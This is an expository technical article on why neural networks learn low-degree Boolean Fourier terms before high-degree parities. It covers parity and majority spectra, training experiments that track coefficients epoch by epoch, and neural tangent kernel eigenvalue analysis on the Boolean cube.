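# Why neural networks learn low-degree Boolean terms and miss high-degree parities

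## Boolean functions, parities and the Fourier spectrum

A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. A parity depends only on whether the number of ones in a chosen set of input bits is odd or even, and the size of that set is the parity's degree. Neural networks tend to fit the low-degree terms of a function first and often never learn the high-degree ones. This tendency, called low-degree bias, is the Boolean form of spectral bias, in which networks fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones.

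A network with one layer of 31 hidden units can compute the parity of 30 bits exactly, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, can recover it from about 40 correctly labelled examples. But ordinary training usually fails to learn it. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which gradient-based methods could not learn parities once the number of input bits was moderately large. Since the network is large enough and the examples are sufficient to identify the parity, the failure must come from how training searches for a solution.

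### Parities and the Fourier expansion

The mathematics is tidier with bits that take the values +1 and −1. The set of all inputs is then the cube $\{-1,+1\}^n$, which has $2^n$ corners, and the parity on a set S of bits is simply their product:

$$\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

Flipping a bit changes the sign of the product if the bit is in S and has no effect otherwise. The empty set gives the constant function 1, the only parity of degree 0. The parity of all n bits is called the full parity.

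The product of two parities is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets, because $x_i^2=1$ and the shared bits cancel. Any parity of at least one bit equals +1 on half the cube and −1 on the other half, so the product of two different parities averages to zero over all inputs. This means that different parities are orthogonal. A learner that has identified 29 of the 30 bits in a parity and predicts with the parity of those 29 is therefore right on exactly half of all inputs, the same as random guessing.

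Orthogonality also gives the expansion. A function on the cube is a list of $2^n$ values, and there are $2^n$ parities, all at right angles to one another, so they form a basis. Every function therefore has exactly one expansion

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x),\qquad \hat f(S)=\text{average over all }x\text{ of }f(x)\chi_S(x).$$

The numbers $\hat f(S)$ are called Fourier coefficients, or Walsh–Hadamard coefficients, and *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (Filmus, 2025) calls the parities Fourier characters. If f takes only the values ±1, each coefficient is the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with the corresponding parity minus the fraction on which it disagrees. For example, with −1 standing for "true", the logical AND of two bits is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_1x_2$.

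The degree of a function is the degree of the largest parity in its expansion with a nonzero coefficient. Degree alone can mislead, as Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, points out with the AND of n bits. It has degree n, yet it is false on all but one input and so is almost constant. A better description records how much of the function sits at each degree. Parseval's identity makes this possible:

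$$\text{average of }f(x)^2=\sum_S\hat f(S)^2.$$

For a function with values ±1, the left side is 1, so the squared coefficients sum to 1. The energy at degree k is the sum of the squared coefficients over all parities of k bits. O'Donnell (2014) calls this quantity Fourier weight in the standard textbook, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. The AND of ten bits has about 99.6% of its energy at degree 0.

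All these averages weight every input equally. Under another input distribution, different parities can be correlated, and the identities above need changing.

Most parities have middling degree. For n = 10 there are 1,024 of them:

| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parities | 1 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
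| Share of the total | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 11.7% | 20.5% | 24.6% | 20.5% | 11.7% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The last row also serves as a baseline. If 1,024 fair coin tosses determine the outputs of a ten-bit function, each squared coefficient has an expected value of 1/1,024. The expected share of energy at each degree therefore equals the share of parities with that degree, and only about 5.5% falls at degree 2 or below. Functions confined to those degrees are rare, and 56 coefficients are enough to specify any one of them.

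### Zeros and ones, and Gaussian elimination

Computer scientists more often write bits as 0 and 1. The substitution $x_i=1-2b_i$ sends 0 to +1 and 1 to −1, and it turns the product of two signs into the exclusive-or of two bits, which in ordinary arithmetic is $b_1+b_2-2b_1b_2$. The substitution is linear in each bit, so a parity of k bits still has degree k, though its 0/1 formula contains a term for every nonempty subset of S. Some authors send 0 to −1 instead, which reverses the sign of some coefficients but does not change any energy.

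In arithmetic modulo 2, by contrast, a parity is the sum of the bits in S, with no products. In the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell and Tan (2012) compare the two forms of this function, which has degree k over the real numbers and degree 1 over the two-element field.

Gaussian elimination uses the second form. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Each labelled example then gives a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknowns $s_1,\dots,s_n$. For example, suppose the three-bit inputs 110, 011 and 010 have labels 1, 1 and 0. The equations are $s_1+s_2=1$, $s_2+s_3=1$ and $s_2=0$, so S consists of bits 1 and 3.

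The parity of a wrong set matches the label of a random example half the time, so it matches all m labels with probability $2^{-m}$. There are fewer than $2^n$ wrong sets, so the chance that any of them matches every label is below $2^{n-m}$. For n = 30, there are over a billion candidates, but 40 random examples are enough to identify the right one with probability above 99.9%. This bound doesn't depend on the size of S. The labels must all be correct, because one wrong label puts a false equation into the system.

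### The majority of five bits

The majority of five bits is the sign that occurs at least three times. One argument gives its whole spectrum. Take a set S that contains bit 1, and group the 32 inputs into 16 pairs that differ only in that bit. In ten of the pairs, the other four bits split unevenly and determine the majority. The majority is then the same for both inputs while $\chi_S$ changes sign, so their contributions to the coefficient cancel. In the other six pairs, the four bits split two against two, so the majority equals $x_1$, and majority times $\chi_S$ is the product of the remaining bits of S. The coefficient is therefore the sum of that product over the six even splits, divided by 16.

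- At degree 1 no bits remain, the product is 1 each time, and the coefficient is 6/16 = 3/8.
- At degree 3 two bits remain. They match in two of the six splits and differ in four, which gives (2 − 4)/16 = −1/8.
- At degree 5 all four bits remain. Two of them are −1 in every split, so the product is always +1 and the coefficient is again 3/8.
- At degrees 2 and 4 an odd number of bits remains. Reversing all four bits turns one even split into another and negates the product, so the sum is zero.

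Majority is symmetric in its inputs, so the same values hold for sets without bit 1. The degree-0 coefficient is the average output, which is zero. The full expansion is

$$\text{Maj}_5(x)=\tfrac38\sum_i x_i-\tfrac18\sum_{i<j<l}x_ix_jx_l+\tfrac38\,x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5.$$

On the input (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1) the three sums are 1, −2 and 1, and the formula gives 3/8 + 2/8 + 3/8 = 1, as it should. Squaring the coefficients and counting the parities gives the energies, with the parity of the same five bits for comparison:

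| Degree | Parities | Majority: coefficient | Majority: energy | Full parity: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3/8 | 45/64 (70%) | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −1/8 | 10/64 (16%) | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3/8 | 9/64 (14%) | 1 (100%) |

The difference matters a great deal for a learner that picks up low degrees first. The approximation up to a given degree with the lowest mean squared error keeps exactly the terms of the function's expansion up to that degree, and its error is the energy of the remaining terms. For majority, the degree-1 part is 3/8 of the sum of the bits. It misses 30% of the energy, but its sign is correct on all 32 inputs. For full parity, the best approximation of degree 4 or less is the constant zero, so learning low-degree terms makes no progress toward the function.

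Majority has 14% of its energy at the top degree mostly because n is small. By O'Donnell's formulas, the energy on the full parity is exactly 1/n of the energy at degree 1. As n grows, the degree-1 energy approaches 2/π, or about 64%, so the energy on the full parity goes to zero.

### Average sensitivity

Average sensitivity, also known as total influence, is a second measure of how jagged a function is. It can be defined without Fourier analysis, as the number of bits whose individual flip would change the output, averaged over inputs.

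The two measures are closely tied. Flipping bit i negates every parity that contains i and leaves the others alone. Half the difference between f before the flip and f after it is therefore the part of the expansion whose sets contain i. For a function with values ±1, this half-difference is ±1 where the flip matters and 0 where it does not, so its mean square is the probability that the flip matters. By Parseval's identity, that probability equals the sum of $\hat f(S)^2$ over the sets containing i. Now add up over all the bits. Each set S enters once for every bit in it, |S| times in all, and so

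$$\text{average sensitivity}=\sum_k k\times(\text{energy at degree }k).$$

For the majority of five bits this gives (1 × 45 + 3 × 10 + 5 × 9)/64 = 1.875. A direct count gives the same value, since each bit is decisive only when the other four split evenly, which has probability 3/8, and 5 × 3/8 = 1.875. The full parity of five bits has average sensitivity 5, because flipping any bit changes its value on every input. Bun (2022) notes in *Influence and Stability* that n is the largest average sensitivity possible on n bits, while that of majority grows only as about $0.8\sqrt n$.

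The formula also shows why degree behaves like frequency. Moving from a corner of the cube to a random neighbouring corner flips one of the n bits, which changes the sign of a k-bit parity with probability k/n. A parity with degree close to n therefore changes sign on almost every move.

### What a small network can represent

A one-hidden-layer ReLU network computes

$$N(x)=\sum_{j}u_j\,[\,w_j\cdot x+b_j\,]_+,$$

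where $[z]_+$ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the input bits, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. As a function of its own weighted sum, one unit is flat up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Several units with different thresholds add up to a bent line, with one bend per unit.

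The weights are usually chosen by gradient descent, which starts from random values and tries to reduce a loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels, such as the mean squared difference. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change with each weight. Each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply: $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, where θ is the vector of all the weights and η sets the step size. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Either way, the update is an average over examples, whereas Gaussian elimination combines individual examples exactly. If that average is close to zero in every direction, the weights hardly move, even if a good solution exists elsewhere.

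For the parity of k bits a good solution certainly exists, with only k + 1 hidden units. The reason is that parity depends on a single number, the count q of bits in S that equal −1. As q runs from 0 to k, parity alternates between +1 and −1, so a line with enough bends can pass through all k + 1 points. Shoshani and Shamir give explicit weights, which in terms of q amount to

$$N=[2q+1]_++\sum_{j=1}^{k}4j(-1)^j\,[2q+1-2j]_+.$$

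At q = 0 only the first unit is active and the output is 1. At q = 1 the output is 3 − 4 = −1, at q = 2 it is 5 − 12 + 8 = 1, and it continues to alternate. The quantity 2q is k minus the sum of the bits in S, so each unit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. All the units share the same input weights, which are equal in size on S and zero elsewhere. For 30 bits, 31 units are enough, and no weight is larger than 120.

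Expressive power therefore does not explain the failure on parity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats what networks can represent and what training finds as separate questions, and parity is a very clear example of the gap between them.

### Three claims under one name

The term "low-degree bias" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

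The bias may already be present before training. The claim is that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a function whose spectrum has more energy at low degrees than the coin-toss baseline. This would depend only on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, since no data are involved.

A different claim is that networks learn low-degree terms before high-degree ones. If so, when a network is trained on a target that mixes degrees, such as five-bit majority, its single-bit coefficients should approach 3/8 well before its five-bit coefficient does. The network could still learn the whole function in the end.

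Another claim is that training never finds certain high-degree parities in any feasible number of steps. The order in which terms are learned doesn't matter here, because a full parity has no low-degree part to learn first. Shoshani and Shamir prove a version of this claim for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained with the correlation loss, which is minus the product of label and output, and with random noise added to each gradient step. The loss doesn't change appreciably until the number of steps is exponential in the parity's degree k. Their theorem applies to each sufficiently large parity individually. Older statistical query bounds, which apply to learners that see only noisy averages, show that any given algorithm fails on some parity but don't identify which one.

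At 30 bits, however, the theorem's probability guarantee is vacuous by the fourth step, so the evidence that networks fail to learn a parity of that size comes from training experiments. The claim also cannot hold for every network. Shoshani and Shamir point to earlier constructions whose contrived architecture and starting weights make gradient training carry out Gaussian elimination, so "never learned" is meaningful only for a specified kind of network, initialization and training method.

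## What a network's spectrum looks like during training

A network with n binary inputs computes a function on the Boolean cube, so it has a Fourier spectrum at every moment of training. Measuring that spectrum repeatedly shows which terms the network learns, in what order, and which it never learns.

### Computing every coefficient

The Walsh–Hadamard transform converts a network's outputs on all $2^n$ inputs into its exact Fourier coefficients. Repeating this calculation after each epoch (one pass through the training data) shows how each coefficient changes during training.

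The fast version of the transform handles one bit at a time. It pairs the inputs that differ only in bit 1, then replaces the two values in each pair with half their sum and half their difference. It then does the same for each remaining bit. For example, the AND of two bits has the values 1, 1, 1 and −1 on the inputs (+,+), (−,+), (+,−) and (−,−). The pass over bit 1 turns these into 1, 0, 0, 1, and the pass over bit 2 gives ½, ½, ½, −½, which are the coefficients of 1, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$.

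For n bits this takes $n2^n$ additions and subtractions, or about 10,000 when n = 10. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (Pavlov, 2026) reports times of 1.8 milliseconds for n = 20 and 185 milliseconds for n = 28 on a consumer graphics card.

Running the network on every input usually takes more computation than the transform. Even a small network can need 12,000 multiplications per input, while the transform needs only n additions. The number of inputs also doubles with each extra bit, from about a million at n = 20 to a trillion at n = 40. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023), in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, call the exact computation intractable above n = 20, but they were considering a training method that needs the full spectrum at every gradient step. Measuring the spectrum only once per epoch can be feasible for inputs a few bits longer,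 but nowhere near n = 40.

### Sampling, hashing and noise

Each coefficient is an average over inputs, so it can be estimated from random inputs for any n. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error for a function with values ±1 is at most 0.01, which is accurate enough to track the coefficient of a parity whose bits are known in advance.

Adding up the squared estimates for every parity of a given degree fails, however, because squaring turns the noise in each estimate into a positive bias of about 1/10,000. For n = 40 there are 138 billion parities of degree 20, so the sum would come out near 14 million, when the true energy of the whole function is 1.

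Searching only the low degrees keeps the sum manageable but misses the high-degree terms. Pavlov estimated the coefficients of several 16-bit functions up to degree 3. For one of them, a parity of four bits, the reconstruction was right on about 48% of inputs, no better than guessing.

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm looks for large coefficients of any degree. It divides the parities into those with bit 1 and those without it, estimates the total energy of each group from random inputs, and discards any group below a threshold. It then splits the surviving groups by bit 2, and so on. Since the energies add up to a fixed total, only a few groups can survive each round. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, adapted the algorithm to trained image and text classifiers. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting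 Codes* (2023) reports tests with 10 to 800 queries on parts of a neural error-correcting code. The estimate settled quickly for the part whose true function is a parity, where a single coefficient holds all the energy. The algorithm is much less useful for a spectrum spread thinly over many parities.

Hashing evaluates the network on a small, structured set of inputs. Gorji and colleagues use all $2^b$ combinations of b random bit strings under bitwise exclusive-or. Many parities take the same values on every input in so small a set, and the transform of the $2^b$ outputs returns one sum of coefficients for each group of matching parities. Two large coefficients in the same group can cancel. With five important parities and b = 7, the chance that a given one shares its group with another is at most 4/128, or about 3%, and drawing new strings changes the groups. But each group mixes parities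 of all degrees, so the sums alone do not give the energy at each degree. Sparse-transform algorithms such as SPRIGHT add steps that identify the individual parities, but need roughly n times as many evaluations.

Random noise gives a cheap summary that does depend on degree. Flip each input bit independently with probability p. Each bit of a parity then contributes an average factor of 1 − 2p, so

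$$\text{average of }f(x)f(x')=\sum_k(1-2p)^k\times(\text{energy at degree }k),$$

where x′ is the noisy copy of x. Pairs of random inputs can estimate the left side at a cost that doesn't grow exponentially with n. If f has values ±1 and the average is C, the energy at degree K and above is at most $(1-C)/(1-(1-2p)^K)$. This bound can be loose. For the majority of five bits with p = 5%, C is 0.83, and the bound allows up to 63% of the energy at degree 3 and above, when the true figure is 30%.

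Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, use a version of this measure for real-valued inputs with Gaussian noise. For inputs of 256 tokens, they estimate that at most 2% of the energy is at degree 15 and above in the language models GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma. Degree here refers to polynomials in real variables, so the result is related to low-degree bias but does not describe a Boolean spectrum. The estimates are for fully trained models, so they do not show how the spectrum changes during training.

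### Five parities on ten bits

Gorji and colleagues took the most direct look at a spectrum during training. Their inputs have ten bits, so the network's spectrum has only 1,024 coefficients, and they computed all of them exactly after every epoch.

Each target was a sum of five parities with equal coefficients, one drawn at random from each degree from 1 to 5. There were 10 possible degree-1 terms and 252 possible degree-5 terms. The network learned this real-valued target by minimizing the mean squared error. Each parity carries a fifth of the target's energy, so missing the degree-5 term adds the same mean squared error over the whole cube as missing the degree-1 term. Any difference between the degrees must therefore come from the network, its training or the sample.

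Each training set held 200 random inputs, about a fifth of the cube. The network was fully connected, with 10 inputs, hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, one output unit, and 12,221 weights and biases in total. Its hidden units were LeakyReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of a negative value where a ReLU gives zero. The optimizer was Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.01. The 125 runs covered five targets, with five training sets per target and five random seeds per training set.

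The coefficients of the low-degree target parities rose first and eventually reached roughly the right values, but those of the high-degree parities did not. At degrees 4 and 5, the network's energy stayed essentially at zero compared with its energy at low degrees. Gorji and colleagues present the timing as heat maps and curves over several hundred epochs. These show the order of learning, but the specific timing should not be expected to carry over to other networks. Because energy can't be negative, an average near zero is strong evidence that at most a few of the 125 runs learned the high-degree terms. An average coefficient near zero would be weaker evidence, since runs with opposite signs could cancel.

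The network also learned parities that were not in the target. Its energy at degrees 2 and 3 kept growing after the fit had stopped improving, and the extra energy went to these parities because the network was fitting a small sample. Measuring only the five target coefficients would not have shown this.

### Spectral approximation error

To measure both kinds of mistake, Gorji and colleagues define the spectral approximation error. For any collection A of parities,

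$$\text{SAE}(A)=\frac{\sum_{S\in A}\big(\hat N(S)-\hat f(S)\big)^2}{\sum_{S\in A}\hat f(S)^2},$$

where $\hat N(S)$ is the network's coefficient and $\hat f(S)$ the target's. A perfect match scores 0 and a network that outputs only zero scores 1. Scores above 1 are possible, and they mean that the network does worse on those parities than outputting nothing at all. If A contains every parity, Parseval's identity makes the SAE equal to the mean squared error over all inputs, divided by the mean square of the target.

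The SAE depends on which parities A includes. Suppose a network learned the target parities of degrees 1 to 3 perfectly and missed the other two. Its SAE would be 2/5 on both the five target parities and the whole spectrum. Any energy on wrong parities would raise only the whole-spectrum figure, so the gap between the two figures measures that energy. In the experiment, the error was considerably higher on the whole spectrum than on the target parities.

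Splitting the error by degree shows where the spurious energy sits. Scale the target's coefficients to 1, let c be the network's coefficient on the target parity of a given degree, and let w be its energy on the other parities of that degree. Then

$$\text{energy}=c^2+w,\qquad \text{SAE}=(1-c)^2+w.$$

If c is steady, any growth in w raises the error and the energy by the same amount. This happened at degrees 2 and 3, where the error fell at first and then rose while the energy continued to grow. At degrees 4 and 5, c and w are both close to zero, so the SAE must be close to 1.

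### Larger and smaller training sets

In the supplement, Gorji and colleagues repeat the experiment with 100, 300 and 400 training examples. With more data, the target coefficients converged in fewer epochs and came closer to their true values. The network also put more energy on high-degree parities by the end, though still not enough to learn those terms properly. At every training-set size, the error on low degrees fell and then rose. Part of the failure at high degree therefore comes from having too little data. The largest set covers only 39% of the cube, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same network would learn the degree-5 term from all 1,024 inputs.

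The experiment also tests only one architecture, optimizer and learning rate. The 125 runs share only five targets, so they measure variation between seeds and samples better than variation between functions. No target has a term above degree 5, so the experiment doesn't test the upper half of the spectrum, including the full parity. The parities are random, so the larger ones do not in general contain the smaller ones, and the results may not carry over to targets where they do. For inputs of 25, 50 and 100 bits, Gorji and colleagues report only how well the networks predict held-out data, because the exact spectrum is infeasible to compute.

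### Late, unlearned or undetermined

A coefficient that is near zero at some point in training can mean several things.

The network may just be learning the term slowly. If so, the term's coefficient will reach the right value with more training, as those of the slower low-degree terms did.

Sometimes the term is still missing when training stops. This alone doesn't show that the network could never learn it, but more epochs won't always help. Once a network fits every training label exactly, the gradient of the squared error is zero, so the weights and coefficients stop changing. A network with 61 times as many parameters as examples can plausibly reach that point, after which more data would help but more epochs would not.

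The sample may also not determine the term. Two hundred labels give 200 linear equations in 1,024 unknown coefficients, so infinitely many functions fit them all. Reing and colleagues give a small example with four data points of five bits each. In all four, bit 3 equals both bit 4 and the product of bits 1 and 2, while bit 5 is constant. If the label equals bit 3, eight of the 32 parities fit it perfectly, including the parity of all five bits.

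When Gorji and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, the same network recovered all five parities from 200 examples. Those examples were therefore enough for a learner that favours functions with few terms, but ordinary training led to a different function.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) gives a cleaner example of a term that the training data leave undetermined. The inputs have 15 bits, the target is $x_1x_2$, and the training set contains every input except those with $x_1=x_2=-1$. On the remaining three quarters of the cube, $x_1+x_2-1$ equals $x_1x_2$, so no amount of training on those inputs can reveal which of the two is the target. The experiments tracked the coefficients of a Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and of a random-features model, a one-hidden-layer network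 in which only the last layer learns. Averaged over ten runs, the coefficient on $x_1x_2$ ended close to zero in both models.

Another target in the same experiments was a sum of fifteen three-bit parities. The excluded inputs left a lower-degree substitute for one of them, and both models learned that substitute and the other fourteen parities. Both could therefore learn degree-3 terms when most of the cube was available for training. The trouble at degree 3 in the ten-bit experiment thus looks more like a result of scarce data than a limit on what networks can learn, although the architectures also differ.

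To isolate the order of learning, an experiment would need to train on the whole cube or draw fresh inputs at every step. The sample would then determine every coefficient, and the only remaining question about a missing term would be whether the network learns it late or never.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The hypothesis that networks learn low-degree terms first predates the ten-bit experiment. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) states it and supports it with experiments. Recent work mostly finds that high degree makes learning harder, but it doesn't measure how the spectrum changes during training.

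Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) make the closest comparison in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small two-layer Transformers on targets whose parities all had the same degree, from 1 to 5. Each target contained 1, 7, 14 or 20 parities. They used 11 random targets for each combination of degree and number of parities, and 8,192 training examples per run. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with degree, and more steeply when the target had more parities. They could not get training to converge above degree 5, and degree 5 took many times longer than the lower degrees.

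Since these targets have no low-degree terms to learn first, the slowdown can't come from competition within the target. In the degree-5 results, a small Transformer also learned terms of the size that the fully connected network missed, using about 40 times as much data. This supports the view that the ten-bit result is a failure under a particular budget. But Lintilhac and Shaikh compare trained networks and do not track each network's coefficients from epoch to epoch.

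In Pavlov's plots of coefficients during training, the parity of two bits took about 3,000 steps to emerge, while AND and OR took fewer than 500. But the model has one adjustable weight for each parity, so its behaviour is weak evidence about ordinary networks, which have to construct parities from weighted sums. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares Transformers with an older kind of network but measures the learned functions by average sensitivity. None of these studies repeats the epoch-by-epoch measurement on a standard fully connected network, so most of the detailed evidence on how energy moves between degrees still comes from the 2023 experiment.

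A problem from physics includes a high-degree parity that a network can learn easily. In *Learning complexity of many-body quantum sign structures*, Schurov, Kravchenko and colleagues (2025) computed exact Boolean spectra of the target functions, not of trained networks. The targets were the signs in the ground states of magnetic systems with up to 24 spins. Networks generalize poorly on the complicated sign patterns, and the difficulty correlates with the number of parities needed to describe the pattern. The simplest nontrivial pattern, the Marshall–Peierls rule, is a single parity over half of the sites, and Schurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple network learned it easily. The inputs in this problem are not uniform over the cube, because the ground state includes only arrangements in which the numbers of up and down spins are as close to equal as possible. Different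 parities can be correlated on such a subset, so a high-degree term may be much easier to find than its degree suggests.

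## How fast wide networks learn each degree

For very wide networks, there is a general rule for how much slower each extra degree is to learn, which the ten-bit experiment does not provide. As the hidden layers widen, the effect of the architecture reduces to a single function of two inputs, called a kernel. On the cube, this kernel determines a separate learning speed for each degree.

### Two kernels

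A kernel takes two inputs, x and y, and returns a number that measures how similar they are. The conjugate kernel (CK) of a network is the average of the product f(x)f(y) over random draws of the weights, where f(x) and f(y) are the network's outputs on x and y. In a very wide network, each output is the sum of many small random contributions, so the outputs on all inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and the CK determines that distribution completely.

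The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes training. A gradient step that raises the output on y also changes the output on x, in proportion to

$$\Theta(x,y)=\sum_j\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial f(y)}{\partial\theta_j},$$

where the sum runs over all the weights. In an ordinary network these derivatives change as the weights move. In a very wide one, no single weight has to move far for the output to change a lot, so the derivatives and the kernel stay almost constant. Training then amounts to linear regression on features that never change. If only the last layer learns, the CK takes the place of the NTK.

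Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, worked out both kernels on the cube for fully connected networks. In general the kernels depend on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. All corners of the cube have the same length, so only the angle matters, and

$$K(x,y)=\Phi(c),\qquad c=\frac{x\cdot y}{n}.$$

The number c is 1 minus twice the fraction of bits in which x and y differ. The depth, the activation function and the variances of the initial weights affect only the shape of Φ. For example, for one hidden layer of ReLUs without biases, the CK is proportional to $\sqrt{1-c^2}+(\pi-\arccos c)\,c$.

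### Every parity is an eigenfunction

A kernel K maps a function g to a new function whose value at x is the average of K(x,y)g(y) over all y. If this operation just multiplies g by a constant, g is an eigenfunction of K and the constant is its eigenvalue. On the cube, every parity is an eigenfunction of both kernels.

Let z be the bitwise product of x and y, so that $z_i=x_iy_i$. Then x·y is the sum of the $z_i$. Since $x_i^2=1$, we also have $y_i=x_iz_i$, and therefore $\chi_S(y)=\chi_S(x)\chi_S(z)$. For a given x, z runs over the whole cube as y does, so

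$$\text{average over }y\text{ of }\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{x\cdot y}{n}\right)\chi_S(y)=\chi_S(x)\times\text{average over }z\text{ of }\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{z_1+\dots+z_n}{n}\right)\chi_S(z).$$

The average on the right does not involve x, so it is the eigenvalue. Renumbering the bits leaves the sum of the $z_i$ unchanged, so the eigenvalue depends only on the size of S. We write $\mu_k$ for the eigenvalue at degree k. The $2^n$ parities form a full basis, so the kernel has no other eigenvalues.

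For the CK, $\mu_k$ is the expected squared Fourier coefficient of a random network on any one parity of k bits, so it describes the bias before training.

For the NTK, $\mu_k$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose a wide network trains on the whole cube with the mean squared error and step size η. At each step, the network's function f changes by −2η times the kernel applied to its error. Expanding the error in parities separates this into one equation per coefficient:

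$$\text{error in }\hat f(S)\text{ after }t\text{ steps}=(1-2\eta\mu_k)^t\times\text{initial error in }\hat f(S).$$

Each coefficient approaches its target independently of all the others. In this limit, low-degree terms neither help nor hinder the high-degree ones.

### A kernel worked by hand

The kernel exp(x·y/n) has eigenvalues that can be calculated by hand. Up to a constant factor, it is the kernel of a network with one hidden layer and an exponential activation function. Practical networks don't use that activation, so the kernel is only an illustration here.

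The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the average over z splits into one factor for each bit. A bit outside S contributes the average of $e^{z/n}$ over z = ±1, which is cosh(1/n). A bit in S contributes the average of $z\,e^{z/n}$, which is sinh(1/n). The eigenvalue is therefore

$$\mu_k=\sinh(1/n)^k\cosh(1/n)^{n-k}.$$

Adding one bit to S multiplies the eigenvalue by tanh(1/n), which is very close to 1/n. At n = 10, each extra degree makes the eigenvalue about ten times smaller.

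A larger step size can't make up for this, because if η exceeds 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the error in the corresponding term grows at each step. The largest eigenvalue here is $\mu_0$, which belongs to the constant term, so the constant term limits how fast the network can learn the other terms. The table uses half the maximum step size, which removes the error in the constant term in a single step.

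| Degree | Number of parities | Eigenvalue | Steps to cut the error to 1% | Share of a random function's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 38.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.105 | 44 | 38.5% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.0104 | 460 | 17.3% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.00104 | 4,600 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 210 | 0.000104 | 47,000 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0000103 | 470,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0000000001 | 48 billion | almost 0 |

A degree-5 term takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as a degree-1 term. The network does learn the full parity, but only after 48 billion steps. In this setting, whether the network learns a term late or never depends on how many steps it is trained for.

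The last column totals all the parities of each degree, so it falls more slowly than the eigenvalue. A random function drawn with this kernel has 94.5% of its expected energy at degree 2 or below, compared with 5.5% for a function whose values are set by coin tosses.

The same pattern holds more widely because high-degree eigenvalues measure how sharply Φ bends. With two bits, c can be 1, 0 or −1, and

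$$\mu_1=\frac{\Phi(1)-\Phi(-1)}{4},\qquad \mu_2=\frac{\Phi(1)-2\Phi(0)+\Phi(-1)}{4}.$$

The degree-1 eigenvalue measures the slope of Φ and the degree-2 eigenvalue its curvature. Each further degree takes one more difference between neighbouring points, and these repeated differences are small when the curve is smooth and the points are close together. Yang and Salman prove that, for fixed k, $n^k\mu_k$ approaches the k-th derivative of Φ at zero as n grows. If these derivatives are similar in size, each extra degree slows learning by a factor of about n. For the CK of the one-layer ReLU network above, the second and fourth derivatives are equal, so with many input bits, degree 4 is learned about n² times more slowly than degree 2, as with the exponential kernel.

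Yang and Salman also tested the kernel's predicted step-size limit on real networks with 1,000 units per layer by searching for the largest learning rate at which training did not diverge. The prediction was very accurate when only the last layer was trained. When all layers were trained, it was usually somewhat too low but still closely correlated with the measured limit. The test covers only the largest eigenvalue, so it provides little evidence about whether real networks follow the kernel at high degrees.

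### Even and odd degrees

Eigenvalues don't always fall from each degree to the next. What Yang and Salman prove for every fully connected network is a weaker result, which they call weak spectral simplicity bias:

$$\mu_0\ge\mu_2\ge\mu_4\ge\dots\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mu_1\ge\mu_3\ge\mu_5\ge\dots$$

The inequality $\mu_{k-2}\ge\mu_k$ holds for both the CK and the NTK. The proof uses the fact that, for any such network, Φ is a power series in c with no negative coefficients. Let T be a set of k − 2 bits, and let a and b be two bits outside it. By the formula for the eigenvalue, $\mu_{k-2}-\mu_k$ is the average of $\Phi\cdot\chi_T(z)\cdot(1-z_az_b)$. The last factor is 0 when $z_a$ and $z_b$ are equal and 2 when they differ, which happens half the time. When they differ, they cancel in the sum inside Φ, which leaves the average of $\Phi\cdot\chi_T$ over the other n − 2 bits. Expanding Φ in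 powers turns this into a sum of products of bits, each of which averages to 0 or 1, with coefficients that are never negative, so $\mu_{k-2}-\mu_k$ is at least zero.

The theorem does not compare an even degree with an odd one, so $\mu_3$ can be larger than $\mu_2$. It also gives no rate of decrease, as Gorji and colleagues point out. A kernel whose eigenvalues are all equal satisfies the theorem's ordering, even though a random function drawn with that kernel has no low-degree bias.

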